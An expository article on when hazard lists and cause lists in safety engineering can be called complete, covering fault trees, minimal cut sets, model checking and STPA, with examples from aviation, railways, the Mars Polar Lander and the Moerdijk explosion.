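# Completeness of hazard lists relative to defined losses, a system model or a level of abstraction

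## What does it mean for a hazard list to be complete?

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that looks for a system's dangerous states before anyone is harmed. Engineers do it for aircraft, railways, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and they usually produce a list of hazards, such as two aircraft flying too close together or a plant releasing toxic gas. Designers then try to eliminate each hazard on the list, or at least reduce its consequences, but they don't do this for hazards the list omits.

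In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) named this worry the completeness question: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? Proof can sometimes answer it. Logic can settle whether a formal design meets its written requirements, but not whether those requirements were adequate. Ladkin cites studies that found inadequate requirements behind most unwelcome incidents in mission-critical systems.

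He also held that two of the most common methods, HAZOP and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), cannot answer the question at all. In HAZOP, which a division of the chemical company ICI developed in 1963, a team takes a quantity such as the flow in a pipe and asks what happens if there is more of it, or less, or if it runs backwards. FMEA lists the ways in which a system or its parts can fail and the effect of each. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, likewise conclude that neither method guarantees completeness. Ladkin (2025), in *A Tutorial on Varieties of Possibility Analysis*, reports that the international standard for FMEA contains nothing on how to show that a list of failure modes is complete, and that he tried and failed to get its committee to add something.

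Many practitioners conclude that nobody can ever know whether a hazard list is complete. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, found this odd, given how much time hazard analysis teams spend discussing that question. The textbook chapter *What is System Safety?* calls the pessimism "not quite true", because some ways of enumerating hazards let an analyst tell. Much of the disagreement goes away once one specifies what the list is supposed to cover.

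### Losses, hazards and causes

The blog Entropic Thoughts gives the example of a child who cannot sensibly promise a parent that he will never have an accident, since accidents depend partly on things he does not control. But he can promise never to stand within his own height of a ledge unless somebody below is ready to catch him. Suppose the ledge is the edge of a raised garden terrace.

A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a child being hurt in a fall. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches a top-down method called STPA, count the loss of anything stakeholders value, so a polluted river or a failed space mission qualifies as well as a death. The loss set of an analysis consists of the losses it is meant to prevent.

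A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its environment. A child standing by a ledge with nobody below is a hazard, because one hard gust could make the child fall. It is still a hazard on a calm day, when the child may stand there for an hour unharmed. A cause is whatever brings the hazard about, such as an unlatched gate, or a parent looking at a phone while a ball rolls towards the edge. A hazard can arise without anything breaking. *What is System Safety?* gives the example of a car travelling too fast for the conditions, which may be in perfect working order.

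Treating the gust as part of the environment is a decision about where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, stresses that the analyst may draw it anywhere, but recommends drawing it around whatever the designers can control. The designers of a chemical plant can prevent a release of gas, but they cannot control the wind or stop people from building houses next door, so their hazard list includes the release but not the wind or the houses.

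In *Fault Tree Handbook*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) make a similar point with a desk telephone. If the problem is a bell too faint to hear from the far end of the house, the system is little more than the telephone. If the problem is a crackling line, the system also includes the cables outside. The analyst also has to decide whether to describe the system down to its screws or down to its molecules. That choice fixes the level of abstraction, which is the amount of detail at which the analysis describes the system and its hazards. The system model is the whole description of the system, covering its parts, connections, behaviour and boundary.

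A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Parents make a small one if a grandmother asks whether the terrace is safe for an afternoon's play and they answer that the gate has a latch, that they tested it this morning, and that one of them will be outside throughout. If they have overlooked a hazard, their argument is incomplete.

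An analyst can search for hazards bottom-up, starting from a fault in a part and asking what would happen if it occurred, or top-down, starting from a bad outcome and asking how it could come about. Bottom-up search soon becomes unmanageable, so Vesely and colleagues call exhaustiveness in this kind of work "a luxury that we cannot afford". They imagine an amplifier that can fail in 30 ways. Ten such amplifiers, each either working or failed in one of those ways, have 31 to the power of 10 joint conditions, or about 820 trillion.

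For a top-down search, Leveson and Thomas advise starting with no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, which is few enough to check for gaps. They also warn against listing causes as hazards. An analyst who lists "brake failure" or "operator is distracted" has narrowed the search too early and will tend to overlook less obvious ways of reaching the same dangerous state.

### Relative completeness

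With these terms the completeness question has an exact form. Let M be the system model. A run of M is a sequence of states s0, s1, s2 and so on that the model allows, with the system and its environment taken together. Let L be the set of loss states, and let H be the hazard list, each entry of which picks out some set of states. Then:

A hazard list H is complete relative to a system model M and a set of loss states L if, in every run of M, every state in L has at least one earlier state that falls under an entry of H.

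A hazard list is complete if no run reaches a loss without first passing through a listed hazard. This can be tested by deleting from the model M every state that the list covers and checking whether any run can still reach L. If so, the list has a gap. *What is System Safety?* expresses the same idea informally as the goal of finding at least one precursor of each possible accident.

Leveson's hazard for air traffic control is that two aircraft violate minimum separation, meaning they come closer than some distance d. In a model where aircraft start more than d apart and move continuously, the distance between them cannot reach zero without first falling below d. Every collision in the model therefore follows a violation of separation, so a list containing only that hazard is complete for collisions. The proof does not depend on any details about pilots, radar or clouds.

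"Aircraft in flight" would also pass this test, because every mid-air collision comes after two aircraft have taken off. The definition catches omissions but doesn't rule out entries that are far too broad. For this reason, Leveson excludes from the hazards any state that the system must normally be in to do its job. Aircraft have to fly, so the hazard should be a state that a designer can prevent, such as aircraft flying too close together.

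Completeness of causes is defined in the same way, one level down. Given a hazard h and a more detailed model M′, which adds the controllers, radios and altimeters, a list of causes is complete relative to M′ and h if every run of M′ that enters h first passes through a listed cause. Suppose the analyst lists two causes for lost separation: a controller assigns the wrong altitude, or a pilot mishears the right one. Two aircraft with badly set altimeters can come too close without either error, so the list of causes is incomplete, although the one-line proof about collisions still holds.

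The Mars Polar Lander shows why that difference matters. Its descent engines had to stop as soon as it landed, and an analyst could have listed "engines stop while the craft is still high above the surface" as a hazard without knowing anything about the sensors. According to Leveson and Thomas, the landing legs produced false sensor signals when they unfolded. The software requirements did not mention this, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

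An analyst can check a list by hand if the model is small enough. Ladkin describes a single-track railway in terms of blocks, the sections of a line. A train is either in one block or in two adjacent ones as it crosses between them. The basic safety rule is that two trains never share a block. With three blocks in a row and two trains, each train has five possible positions, so the pair has 25. In 15 of these, some block contains at least part of both trains. Those 15 are the only hazardous situations that can be described in terms of which blocks the trains occupy.

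Ladkin notes that a train can also hit a fallen tree, or a load that a passing helicopter has dropped on the track. The vocabulary has no words for trees or helicopters, so neither can appear on the list, and the list is complete without them. Under the definition, a complete list stays complete when an entry is added, but it can become incomplete when a loss is added to L or a behaviour to M. A proof of completeness therefore covers only losses in L and behaviour in M.

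### Splitting the cases into A and not-A

Counting works for 25 situations but fails for most real systems, so analysts also use logic. If every case in a set definitely has or definitely lacks a property A, then every case falls under either A or not-A. *Logical division*, Frické's encyclopedia article on classification, explains that defining one class as the negation of the other rules out both overlaps and gaps. The analyst can then divide not-A into B and not-B, and keep dividing in this way without creating a gap. A list built like this is complete by construction, so nobody has to search for missing entries.

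Ladkin uses such a split on the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025. The aircraft had too little thrust and lift, taken together, to keep climbing after take-off. Three possibilities follow "by simple logic": too little thrust, too little lift, or too little of both. He then lists the possible causes of too little lift after a normal-looking take-off run, which are too low a speed when the nose lifts, or flaps and slats in the wrong position. This second list rests on aerodynamics, and he words it more cautiously, writing that there "seem to be" these possibilities. The logical split was sound, but it could not explain the loss of thrust. The explanation came from the flight data recorder, which showed that both fuel switches had moved to cut-off within a second of each other, just after lift-off.

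A split of this kind is always exhaustive, but it may not be informative. Frické quotes the Victorian logician W. Stanley Jevons, who imagined dividing the counties of England into Middlesex and not-Middlesex, then the remainder into Surrey and not-Surrey, and so on, and called the procedure useless. The first division covers every county but doesn't help someone looking for Cornwall. On the terrace, "the child is hurt in a fall" and "the child is hurt in some other way" cover every possible injury, but the second entry includes harm from wasps, hot tea and the neighbour's dog, so it is too broad to be much use to a parent.

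Lists of positive names, by contrast, are informative but may not cover every case. Frické's example is the division of vertebrates into mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, which leaves out frogs. To make a list both informative and complete, the analyst needs a fact about the system that shows that the leftover category is empty. The collision argument divided collisions into those that follow a loss of separation and those that do not, and the second category is empty because motion is continuous.

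### How a true claim can mislead

The set of losses may itself be incomplete. Leveson and Thomas describe car ferries in Washington State that came to a standstill because a local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as a parked car on a ferry does. If theft was the only loss considered, an analysis of the device could have been complete and correct without covering this problem. They advise recording which losses the analysis excludes, so that a reader can at least object. Leveson's example of a careful loss set, for a spacecraft bound for an icy moon, even includes the possibility that a future mission would mistake microbes from Earth for native life.

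The model may also be false. Ladkin's railway model assumes that no train lies across three blocks, so if an operator runs a train longer than the middle block, the count of 25 is wrong. Vesely and colleagues give a numerical example of a related mistake, leaving out events beyond the system boundary. Suppose the events inside the boundary have probabilities of about one in a thousand, and designers duplicate parts to reduce this to one in a million. If events just outside the boundary have a probability of one in ten thousand, they now dominate, and the system is a hundred times less safe than its analysts believe.

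Rae (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, thinks this problem is inherent in hazard analysis. He argues that the more effort engineers put into making a model analysable, the less it resembles the real world, and the more likely it is that the safety problems lie outside the analysis. Earlier in the same exchange, Ladkin had pointed out that engineers can now show some critical software to be free of run-time errors, which they could not do thirty years before. That is a real achievement, but a model of program code is nearly identical to the code itself. It is weaker evidence about railways, where somebody has to decide whether the model should include trees.

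Ladkin has better answers elsewhere. One is to start with a description so simple that it is almost obviously correct, then prove each more detailed version against it. Another, from his first post in the exchange, is to state a criterion of relative completeness, show that the list meets it, then ask which phenomena the criterion does not cover and try to characterise them. Rae may well be right about the general tendency, though neither he nor Ladkin offered measurements. If he is, the model is where to look for problems, and the claim that the list is complete relative to that model still holds.

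A hazard list may also be written at a level of abstraction too coarse to act on. Leveson and Thomas include the hazard "Aircraft experiences an unsafe state" in their collection of common mistakes. A list containing only this hazard is complete for any aviation accident, because an aircraft on its way to an accident is by definition in an unsafe state. But a designer can't act on it, whereas "aircraft violate minimum separation" gives the designer a distance to measure and keep. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, asks that analysts know which types of hazard they have found and which remain uninvestigated. An analyst who has written down only "unsafe state" can truthfully claim a complete list without having investigated any of these types.

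## How does a fault tree make a list of causes complete?

A fault tree is a diagram with one unwanted event, called the top event, at the top and the combinations of simpler events that could produce it branching out below. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the manual by Vesely and colleagues was by then the leading technical source on the method.

A fault tree yields a provably complete list of causes if the analyst omits nothing at any step. Drawing the tree doesn't ensure that nothing is omitted. Vesely and colleagues warn that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive", because they are only the ones that the analyst finds most credible.

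### One step at a time

The analyst starts by choosing the top event. If it is too general, the tree becomes unmanageable, and if it is too specific, the tree covers too little of the system. For the Minuteman missile, three trees were enough, with top events such as an accidental ignition of the motor. The analyst must also specify what happens and when for every event in the tree. For example, a pump is supposed to run, but it may burst the tank it is filling if it runs for more than 60 seconds.

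Next the analyst looks for the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of the top event. "Immediate" means only one step back. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of units in which D sends a signal to E, and D needs a signal from either B or C. The top event is that E gets no signal, and its immediate cause is that D sends none. Either D receives a signal and still sends nothing, or D receives no signal. These are the only two possibilities, because D must either receive a signal or not. An analyst who goes directly from "no signal to E" to "no signal to D" misses the case where D itself is broken.

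Gates join the events. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, so "D sends nothing" sits above an OR gate with the two cases as inputs. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur. "D receives no signal" sits above an AND gate because B and C must both send nothing. The analyst then treats each new event as a small top event and repeats the procedure, defining all the inputs to one gate before tracing any of them further.

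When the event is a fault in a single component, it falls into one of three kinds defined by Vesely and colleagues. In a primary fault, the component fails under conditions it was built to withstand, as when a tank with a bad weld bursts below its design pressure. In a secondary fault, it fails under conditions beyond those, as when the tank bursts above its design pressure. In a command fault, the component works properly but at the wrong time or place, usually because it received a wrong signal. The three kinds cover every such fault because the component has either failed or not, and if it has failed, the conditions were either within its limits or beyond them.

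An analyst who skips a step can miss a major cause. In one of the manual's exercises, a pump fills a tank, and a pressure switch is supposed to stop the pump when the tank is full. The switch does this by opening a relay that feeds power to the pump motor, and a timer is supposed to cut the power if the switch fails. Students tend to go directly from "tank ruptures" to the pressure switch and miss the relay, whose contacts can jam shut and keep the pump running even if the switch and the timer both work. With the failure probabilities the manual assumes, the relay accounts for 86% of the risk of rupture.

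A circle marks a basic event, where the analyst has decided to stop tracing causes, usually because the event is the failure of a single component. A diamond marks an undeveloped event, whose causes the analyst has left untraced because the event matters too little or the information is missing. Diamonds therefore show where the list of causes is incomplete, but the tree does not show where the analyst failed to think of a cause.

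### From a tree to a list

Consider a tank that holds gas under pressure. A regulator controls the inflow using readings from a pressure sensor, and a relief valve lets gas out if the pressure climbs too far. An analyst reasons that the tank ruptures if the inflow is too high and the relief valve is stuck shut. The inflow is too high if the regulator sticks open or the sensor reads too low. Write R for the stuck regulator, S for the wrong sensor and V for the stuck relief valve. Then:

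Rupture = (R or S) and V = (R and V) or (S and V)

The right-hand side gives the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to produce the top event. This tree has two, {R, V} and {S, V}. The tank also ruptures if all three parts go wrong, but that set isn't minimal, because it still produces a rupture without R or without S. Two analysts may draw trees of different shapes for the same top event, but logically equivalent trees have the same minimal cut sets.

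Suppose that over some fixed period the regulator sticks with probability 0.01, the sensor fails with probability 0.005 and the relief valve sticks with probability 0.001. If these events are independent, the first cut set has probability 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, and the second has probability 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.000005. Their sum, 0.000015, double-counts the cases in which all three parts fail, but these are so rare that the error hardly matters.

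The independence assumption matters far more. If dirt in the gas jams both the regulator and the relief valve, both may stick at the same time. In the extreme case where the relief valve sticks every time the regulator does, the first cut set has probability 0.01, a thousand times the earlier figure. Vesely and colleagues give an example of a cut set with four failures, three of them in timers. If the timers are identical and one shared cause can disable them all, two events are enough to cause all four failures. The list of cut sets is the same in both examples, so the probability calculated from a complete list can be badly wrong.

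### The completeness result

Call a gate complete if the event above it never occurs without the events below it, meaning at least one of them for an OR gate and all of them for an AND gate. The result is then:

If every gate in a fault tree is complete, the top event occurs only when all the events in at least one minimal cut set occur.

If the top event has occurred, we can trace its causes down the tree. At each OR gate we reach, at least one input must have occurred, so we follow one that has. At each AND gate, all the inputs must have occurred, so we follow them all. The tree is finite, so the search ends at a set of basic events that have all occurred. By the logic of the gates, these events are enough to produce the top event, so they include a minimal cut set.

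Designers can rule out the top event by preventing one event in every minimal cut set. For the tank, they could make sure that the relief valve never sticks, which blocks both cut sets, or that neither the regulator nor the sensor ever goes wrong.

The proof that a cut set must occur relies on the "necessary" part of "immediate, necessary and sufficient". The "sufficient" part keeps out events that could not bring about the event above them. An analyst can get one part right and the other wrong, and in the tank tree the necessary part is wrong at the first gate.

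### The missing branch

Leveson and Thomas describe another way for a tank to burst. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, weakening it until the tank ruptures at its ordinary operating pressure. This can happen even if the regulator, the sensor and the relief valve all work. Since nothing else has to go wrong, corrosion is a minimal cut set on its own. If it has a probability of 0.0001, the total rises from 0.000015 to 0.000115, nearly eight times the first estimate.

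A relief valve that sticks half as often lowers the risk by about 6.5%, because it does nothing about corrosion. An engineer who trusted the first tree might buy one expecting it to halve the risk.

The first gate can be redrawn so that its inputs cover every rupture. Let p be the pressure in the tank, s the pressure that the wall can withstand at that moment, and d the design pressure, which a sound wall withstands. The tank ruptures when p is greater than s. If p is above d, the load is too high. If p is at most d, then s, which is less than p, is also below d, so the wall is weaker than it should be. Every rupture therefore involves a load that is too high or a strength that is too low.

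This gate is exhaustive by the definition of "rupture", so the analyst can draw it without knowing anything about regulators or rust. Even a forklift punching a hole in the tank falls under low strength, because a wall with a hole in it can't hold any pressure.

The list of causes of low strength is still open. It includes corrosion, bad welds, metal fatigue and the wrong grade of steel, and the definition of strength doesn't determine where it ends. The analyst can make another exhaustive split, into walls that are too thin and walls that are thick enough but too weak. Somebody still has to know what makes walls thin. The list of causes of high pressure is also open, because a fire next to the tank can raise the pressure while the regulator and the sensor both work.

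The redrawn gate is still useful because an inspector can measure strength. Filling the tank with water and pumping it up past its working pressure will expose a wall that is too weak, whether the reason is rust or a bad weld. The inspector doesn't need a complete list of causes to run this test, though the result is less informative about the wall's strength next year. A branch labelled "unknown causes" would also make the gate's list complete on paper, but nobody could test for it.

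Following the rules of Vesely and colleagues would have revealed this omission. Their division of component faults puts "the tank fails below its design pressure" directly under the top event. In their pump exercise, that event has a probability of 5 in a million and makes up 14% of the total risk. They don't trace its causes further.

### Proving that a gate is complete

The definition of rupture settles whether the first gate is complete, but for most gates the answer depends on how the machinery behaves over time. *Formal fault tree semantics* (Schellhorn, Thums and Reif, 2002) therefore gives gates a precise meaning in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. *Deductive Cause-Consequence Analysis (DCCA)* (Ortmeier, Reif and Schellhorn, 2005) gives the example of a hazard H above an AND gate with inputs A and B. The gate is complete if, in every run of the system,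 A and B have occurred together before H occurs. For an OR gate, it is enough that A or B has occurred before H.

This is relative completeness applied to one gate at a time. If the system model has finitely many states, a program called a model checker can search all of them and either prove the formula or produce a run that violates it. Once it has proved the formula for every gate, the result about minimal cut sets follows.

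The test can pass a gate that omits nothing but is too broad, just as "aircraft in flight" is too broad as a hazard for collisions. Suppose a system has two redundant units, and the hazard occurs only if both fail. The right gate is an AND gate, but an OR gate also passes the test, because if both units have failed before the hazard, at least one of them has. The OR gate has two cut sets of one event each, which wrongly implies that a single failure could cause the hazard.

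Ortmeier and colleagues avoid this by testing sets of failures directly, without the events in the middle of the tree. Let Δ be the set of all the failures in the model and Γ some subset of it. They call Γ critical for a hazard H if the model satisfies:

E(λ until H), where λ means that no failure in Δ outside Γ has occurred

A set of failures Γ is critical if, in at least one run, the hazard occurs and no failure outside Γ comes before it. A critical set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is critical. With the two redundant units, neither failure is critical alone, so the only minimal critical set contains both. If the analyst has found all the minimal critical sets, preventing one failure in each of them prevents the hazard.

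The empty set of failures needs its own test, because if it is critical, the hazard can occur when nothing has failed, which means that the design itself is wrong. Ortmeier and colleagues found such a design error in the height control of the Elbe road tunnel in Hamburg. Overhigh vehicles fit only through the newest of the tunnel's four tubes, so the system tracks them with light barriers and overhead detectors and closes the entrance if one heads for the wrong tube. In the model, an overhigh vehicle could hit the tunnel entrance even with every sensor working, if two such vehicles passed the first light barrier at the same moment and then drove at very different speeds.

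They added this simultaneous passing to the list of failures, which now had 13 entries. Five were critical on their own. Three of these were the simultaneous passing, a missed detection at the last detector and a false detection at the second light barrier. The other two were journeys through a section of the approach that took longer than the 30 minutes its timer allowed, perhaps because of a traffic jam. They then tested the remaining eight entries together and found that they weren't critical. No subset of those eight is critical either, so the list of five is complete. Testing every combination of the 13 entries would have taken 2 to the power of 13, or 8,192, proofs. They needed 18, which the model checker finished in a few minutes.

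The proof holds only for the given model, hazard and 13 entries. Ortmeier and colleagues say their method isn't meant to discover failure modes, which the analyst has to build into the model beforehand. For example, a model of the gas tank might allow the pressure to rise only through the regulator or the sensor, and the wall to give way only above the design pressure. A model checker would then correctly pass the first tree, which leaves out corrosion, because no run of that model contains a corroded wall.

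### Accidents in which nothing failed

Leveson raises a more basic objection in the 2026 article *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, arguing that fault trees and similar tools rest on the assumption that accidents come from component failures. On this view, a tree built from failures omits every accident in which the parts worked as their designers intended but their combination was dangerous. Thomas likewise argues, in a report for Sandia National Laboratories, that fault tree analysis overlooks flawed requirements, software errors and harmful interactions between components.

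Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. The operators thought the reactor was starting too slowly and added heat. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could handle, and the reactor exploded. Leveson stresses that the safety devices all worked as designed.

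One reply is that a fault tree need not be built out of failures. Vesely and colleagues allow any event that contributes to the top event, and they illustrate the difference between a fault and a failure with an example from the American Civil War. General Beauregard sent an order by messenger, then two amended versions by two more messengers. All three arrived, but out of sequence, which had a harmful effect on the battle. No messenger failed, but the event still belongs in the tree as a fault. Similarly, one of the five causes of a collision at the Elbe tunnel is simply that two vehicles pass a barrier together.

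The Moerdijk explosion can be broken down in the same way. The pressure in a closed vessel rises only if the gas gets hotter, the amount of gas grows or the space for it shrinks. The amount of gas grows only if more enters or forms than leaves. Each of these conditions can be stated without naming a failure. The reaction with the catalyst comes under gas forming, and the closed outlet under too little gas leaving.

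The objection applies to the way people learn to draw fault trees, not to fault trees themselves. Under the manual's instructions, the analyst continues the tree until reaching "basic component failures of one sort or another". An analyst who follows these instructions will look for a stuck valve at Moerdijk, where the valves were working.

A better tree would not have supplied the missing knowledge of the chemistry either. According to Leveson, everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. An analyst using an exhaustive gate would have had to write down "gas forms inside the reactor", but would probably have crossed it out because of the old tests.

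## What does STPA make complete, and what does it leave open?

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is Leveson's alternative to the fault tree. It treats safety as a control problem, so the analyst looks for dangerous commands before broken parts. The method can therefore cover accidents like the one at Moerdijk, where all the safety devices worked.

Some of the lists that STPA produces are provably complete, given the diagram the analyst has drawn. Others contain only the causes that the analyst and the project's experts could think of.

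### The four steps

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), a set of training slides, applies the method to the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the engines too early.

First, the analyst states the losses and the hazards. In this case, the loss is the mission, and the hazard is that the engines stop while the craft is still high above the surface. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get a constraint the design has to enforce: the engines must keep running until the craft lands. On a large project, the analyst may also split the hazards into sub-hazards here.

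Second, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each process and what feedback returns. On the lander, a program called the thruster controller can send the command "disable thrusters", and sensors on the landing legs send back a signal when they detect touchdown. Every controller, whether a program, a person or a company, has a control algorithm, which is the set of rules it uses to choose commands. It also has a process model, which is its current information about the process it controls, such as whether the lander is on the ground.

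Larger systems have several layers. In aviation, air traffic control sits above the flight crew, the crew above the aircraft's automation, and the automation above the brakes and engines. A downward arrow in the diagram means that one layer can give commands to the layer below, which may not carry them out.

Third, the analyst goes through the commands and looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands whose presence, absence, timing or duration leads to a hazard in a given context. One example is "the thruster controller disables the thrusters while the lander is in the air". The context matters because the same command is correct after landing. Leveson and Thomas point out that if a command were unsafe in every context, engineers would never have put it in the design.

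Fourth, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a safe command could fail to take effect. On the real lander, the vibration of the unfolding legs made the sensors send a brief touchdown signal, which was within their specification. The software was not supposed to be running yet, but its engineers had it start early to even out the processor's load. The controller's process model now indicated that the craft had landed, so the controller disabled the thrusters. The lander fell and hit the surface at about 80 kilometres per hour.

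### Are there only four types of unsafe control action?

Leveson and Thomas sort unsafe control actions into four types:

1. The controller does not give the command, and this leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives the command, and this leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. A continuous command stops too soon or lasts too long.

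They call this list "provably complete", though they give no proof alongside the claim. For a command that is either on or off, the proof is short. Let c(t) be 1 if the command is present at time t and 0 if it is absent. Let P(t) be the set of values that the safety constraints permit at that time, which may be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. A violation is any time t at which c(t) is not in P(t). Then either:

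c(t) = 1 and P(t) = {0}, or c(t) = 0 and P(t) = {1}

In the first case the command is present when it is forbidden, and in the second it is absent when it is required. These are the only two cases because c(t) has only two possible values.

For the command "disable thrusters", the set of permitted values P(t) is {0} during the descent, because the engines have to run. After touchdown it is {1}, because the engines must stop at once to avoid damage, perhaps with a short grace period in which either value is acceptable. The command comes too early if it is present while P(t) is still {0}, and too late if it is absent for a while after P(t) has become {1}. It stops too soon if it is absent while still required, and lasts too long if it is present when no longer permitted. It is in the wrong order if it is present before something that should have come first.

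The claim is therefore correct, but the first two types would have been enough. Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), accordingly uses only two types, Provided and Not Provided, in the formal version of the method.

Keeping four types is useful in practice because analysts can overlook cases that the list doesn't name. The fourth type in Leveson's *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) covered only commands that stop too soon. Commands that last too long were added in 2011, after Thomas's procedure had found unsafe control actions that earlier analyses missed. The 2004 list had no logical gap, since a command that lasts too long is a case of giving an unsafe command, but analysts still overlooked such cases. Thomas also keeps separate columns for "too early" and "too late" in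 his tables because he found that people notice more causes of accidents when the prompts are explicit.

Many commands also have an amount. An aircraft's brake controller chooses how hard to brake as well as whether to brake. P(t) is then a set of permitted levels, and if they form a range, any level outside it is either too low or too high. The handbook treats these as subcategories of the second type, along with commands in the wrong direction, such as braking harder on one side. A spoken instruction from an air traffic controller is harder to divide up, because it might name the wrong runway, which is not an error of amount. The second type still covers this error, since the controller has given an unsafe command, but it gives the analyst little help in thinking of this error.

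### Commands that are not in the diagram

The proof covers only commands that the analyst has drawn. At Moerdijk, according to Leveson, the automatic control system did not stop the process when temperature and pressure reached unsafe levels, and the accident report does not explain why the designers gave it no emergency stop. If an analyst had copied the control structure from the plant's design, this controller would have had no "stop" command, so the table would have had no row for the controller failing to give it.

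As a partial remedy, Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to give each controller responsibilities that together enforce the safety constraints, and then to check that each controller has the commands and feedback it needs to carry out its responsibilities. A constraint such as "the pressure in the reactor must stay below its limit" would prompt the analyst to ask who stops the process if the pressure keeps rising. But this helps only if someone takes the question seriously, and at Moerdijk everyone believed that a runaway reaction was impossible.

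A hazard can also arise without any unsafe control action. If the lander ran out of fuel, its engines would stop in mid-air even though the controller had issued no unsafe command. A complete list of unsafe control actions is therefore not a complete list of causes, even for a single hazard. This is why the fourth step also has to cover safe commands that are not carried out correctly.

### Which contexts should the analyst consider?

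For the lander, "in the air" is an easy context to think of. Most commands have many more possible contexts, and Thomas's thesis replaces guesswork with what he calls context tables. The analyst chooses the variables that matter to the hazards, lists the possible values of each, and considers every combination.

His example is an automatic controller for train doors. The hazards are that the doors close on somebody, that they open while the train is moving or away from a station, and that people cannot get out in an emergency. Four variables with two values each give 16 contexts. The table showing when it is hazardous for the controller not to open the doors covers all 16 in six rows, because some variables make no difference once others have a certain value.

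| Train | Emergency | Position | Doorway | Contexts covered | Hazardous not to open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | 8 | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At platform | Person in it | 1 | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At platform | Clear | 1 | No |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Person in it | 1 | No |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Clear | 1 | No |

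The table's rows cover all 16 combinations of these variables, but some of the answers depend on decisions the analyst made elsewhere. Passengers will be annoyed if their train stops at a platform and the doors stay shut, but Thomas marks this context as safe because inconvenience is not among the losses. If it were, the context would be hazardous. When somebody is stuck in the doorway away from a platform, Thomas assumes it is better to keep the doors shut and alert the crew, in case the passenger falls out.

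The table can also reveal a conflict, a context in which giving a command leads to one hazard and withholding it leads to another. If there is a fire on board while the train is moving, for example, opening the doors could let passengers fall out, but keeping them shut traps people with the fire. In the notation above, P(t) is empty, so no command is safe. Thomas's formal method searches for every such conflict. He recommends changing the design in these cases, for instance by letting passengers move to the next carriage and having the train brake automatically.

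The method cannot detect a missing variable. Suppose the train has doors on both sides and the platform is on the left. Thomas's companion table marks the command to open the doors as safe when the train has stopped at the platform and there is no emergency. But if the controller opens the doors on the right, a passenger can step out onto the tracks. None of the variables refers to sides, so this context cannot appear in the table, just as a fallen tree cannot appear in Ladkin's railway model. Thomas acknowledges that his approach is "not infallible", because it relies on the user to find the relevant variables and values.

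To help with this, he derives the variables from the wording of the hazards. For a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, one hazard is that the beam hits a part of the patient it must not hit. This hazard involves exactly two variables, the area the machine is about to irradiate and the area that is off limits. No variable can be missing at this level, because the hazard is an overlap between the two areas.

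The analyst then breaks each variable down. The irradiated area depends on where the patient is and where the beam points, and the patient's position depends on where the table is and where the patient lies on it. These steps require knowledge of the machine and of patients, whose organs move when they breathe. Anything the hazards omit is also missing from the variables. An analyst who starts from the hazard "doors open when the train is moving or not in a station" will identify the train's speed and position as variables, but not the side on which the doors open.

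Thomas applied the same procedure to a valve on the main steam line of a nuclear power plant. Closing the valve isolates a leak, but it also stops the steam generator from cooling the reactor adequately. Four yes-or-no variables define 16 contexts: whether a tube in the steam generator has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe is leaking, whether the steam line is leaking, and whether the other support systems are working adequately. The resulting requirement is to close the valve in 13 of these contexts. Thomas describes the requirements as complete because they include all the contexts in which the valve must close.

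Two of the three remaining contexts have no leak or rupture. In the third, a tube has ruptured and the support systems are inadequate. Thomas assumes that it may then be best to leave the valve open to keep as much cooling as possible, and asks experts to check this. Listing every combination ensured that someone considered this case, but it could not show whether the assumption was right.

A program can generate the combinations. The door controller has four commands (open, stop opening, close and stop closing), which gives 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 candidates if we count giving and withholding each command separately. These include every unsafe control action that the variables can express, so the engineers only have to cross out the harmless ones. A program could do this too if it had an accurate model of how every component behaves, but such a model rarely exists early in a project. The engineers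 therefore do it themselves, and they can cross out an unsafe action by mistake.

### Where can the fault lie?

Once the analyst has an unsafe control action, the fourth step is to explain how it could happen. Thomas quotes a complaint that the third step works well but the fourth "feels ad-hoc". His answer is to sort the scenarios into four classes, one for each part of the control loop. For the lander, they are:

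1. **Controller.** The touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air, but the controller disables the thrusters anyway.
2. **Feedback path.** The lander is in the air, but the feedback does not show this, and the controller disables the thrusters.
3. **Control path.** The controller does not send the command, but the lander receives it.
4. **Controlled process.** The lander does not receive the command, but the thrusters stop anyway.

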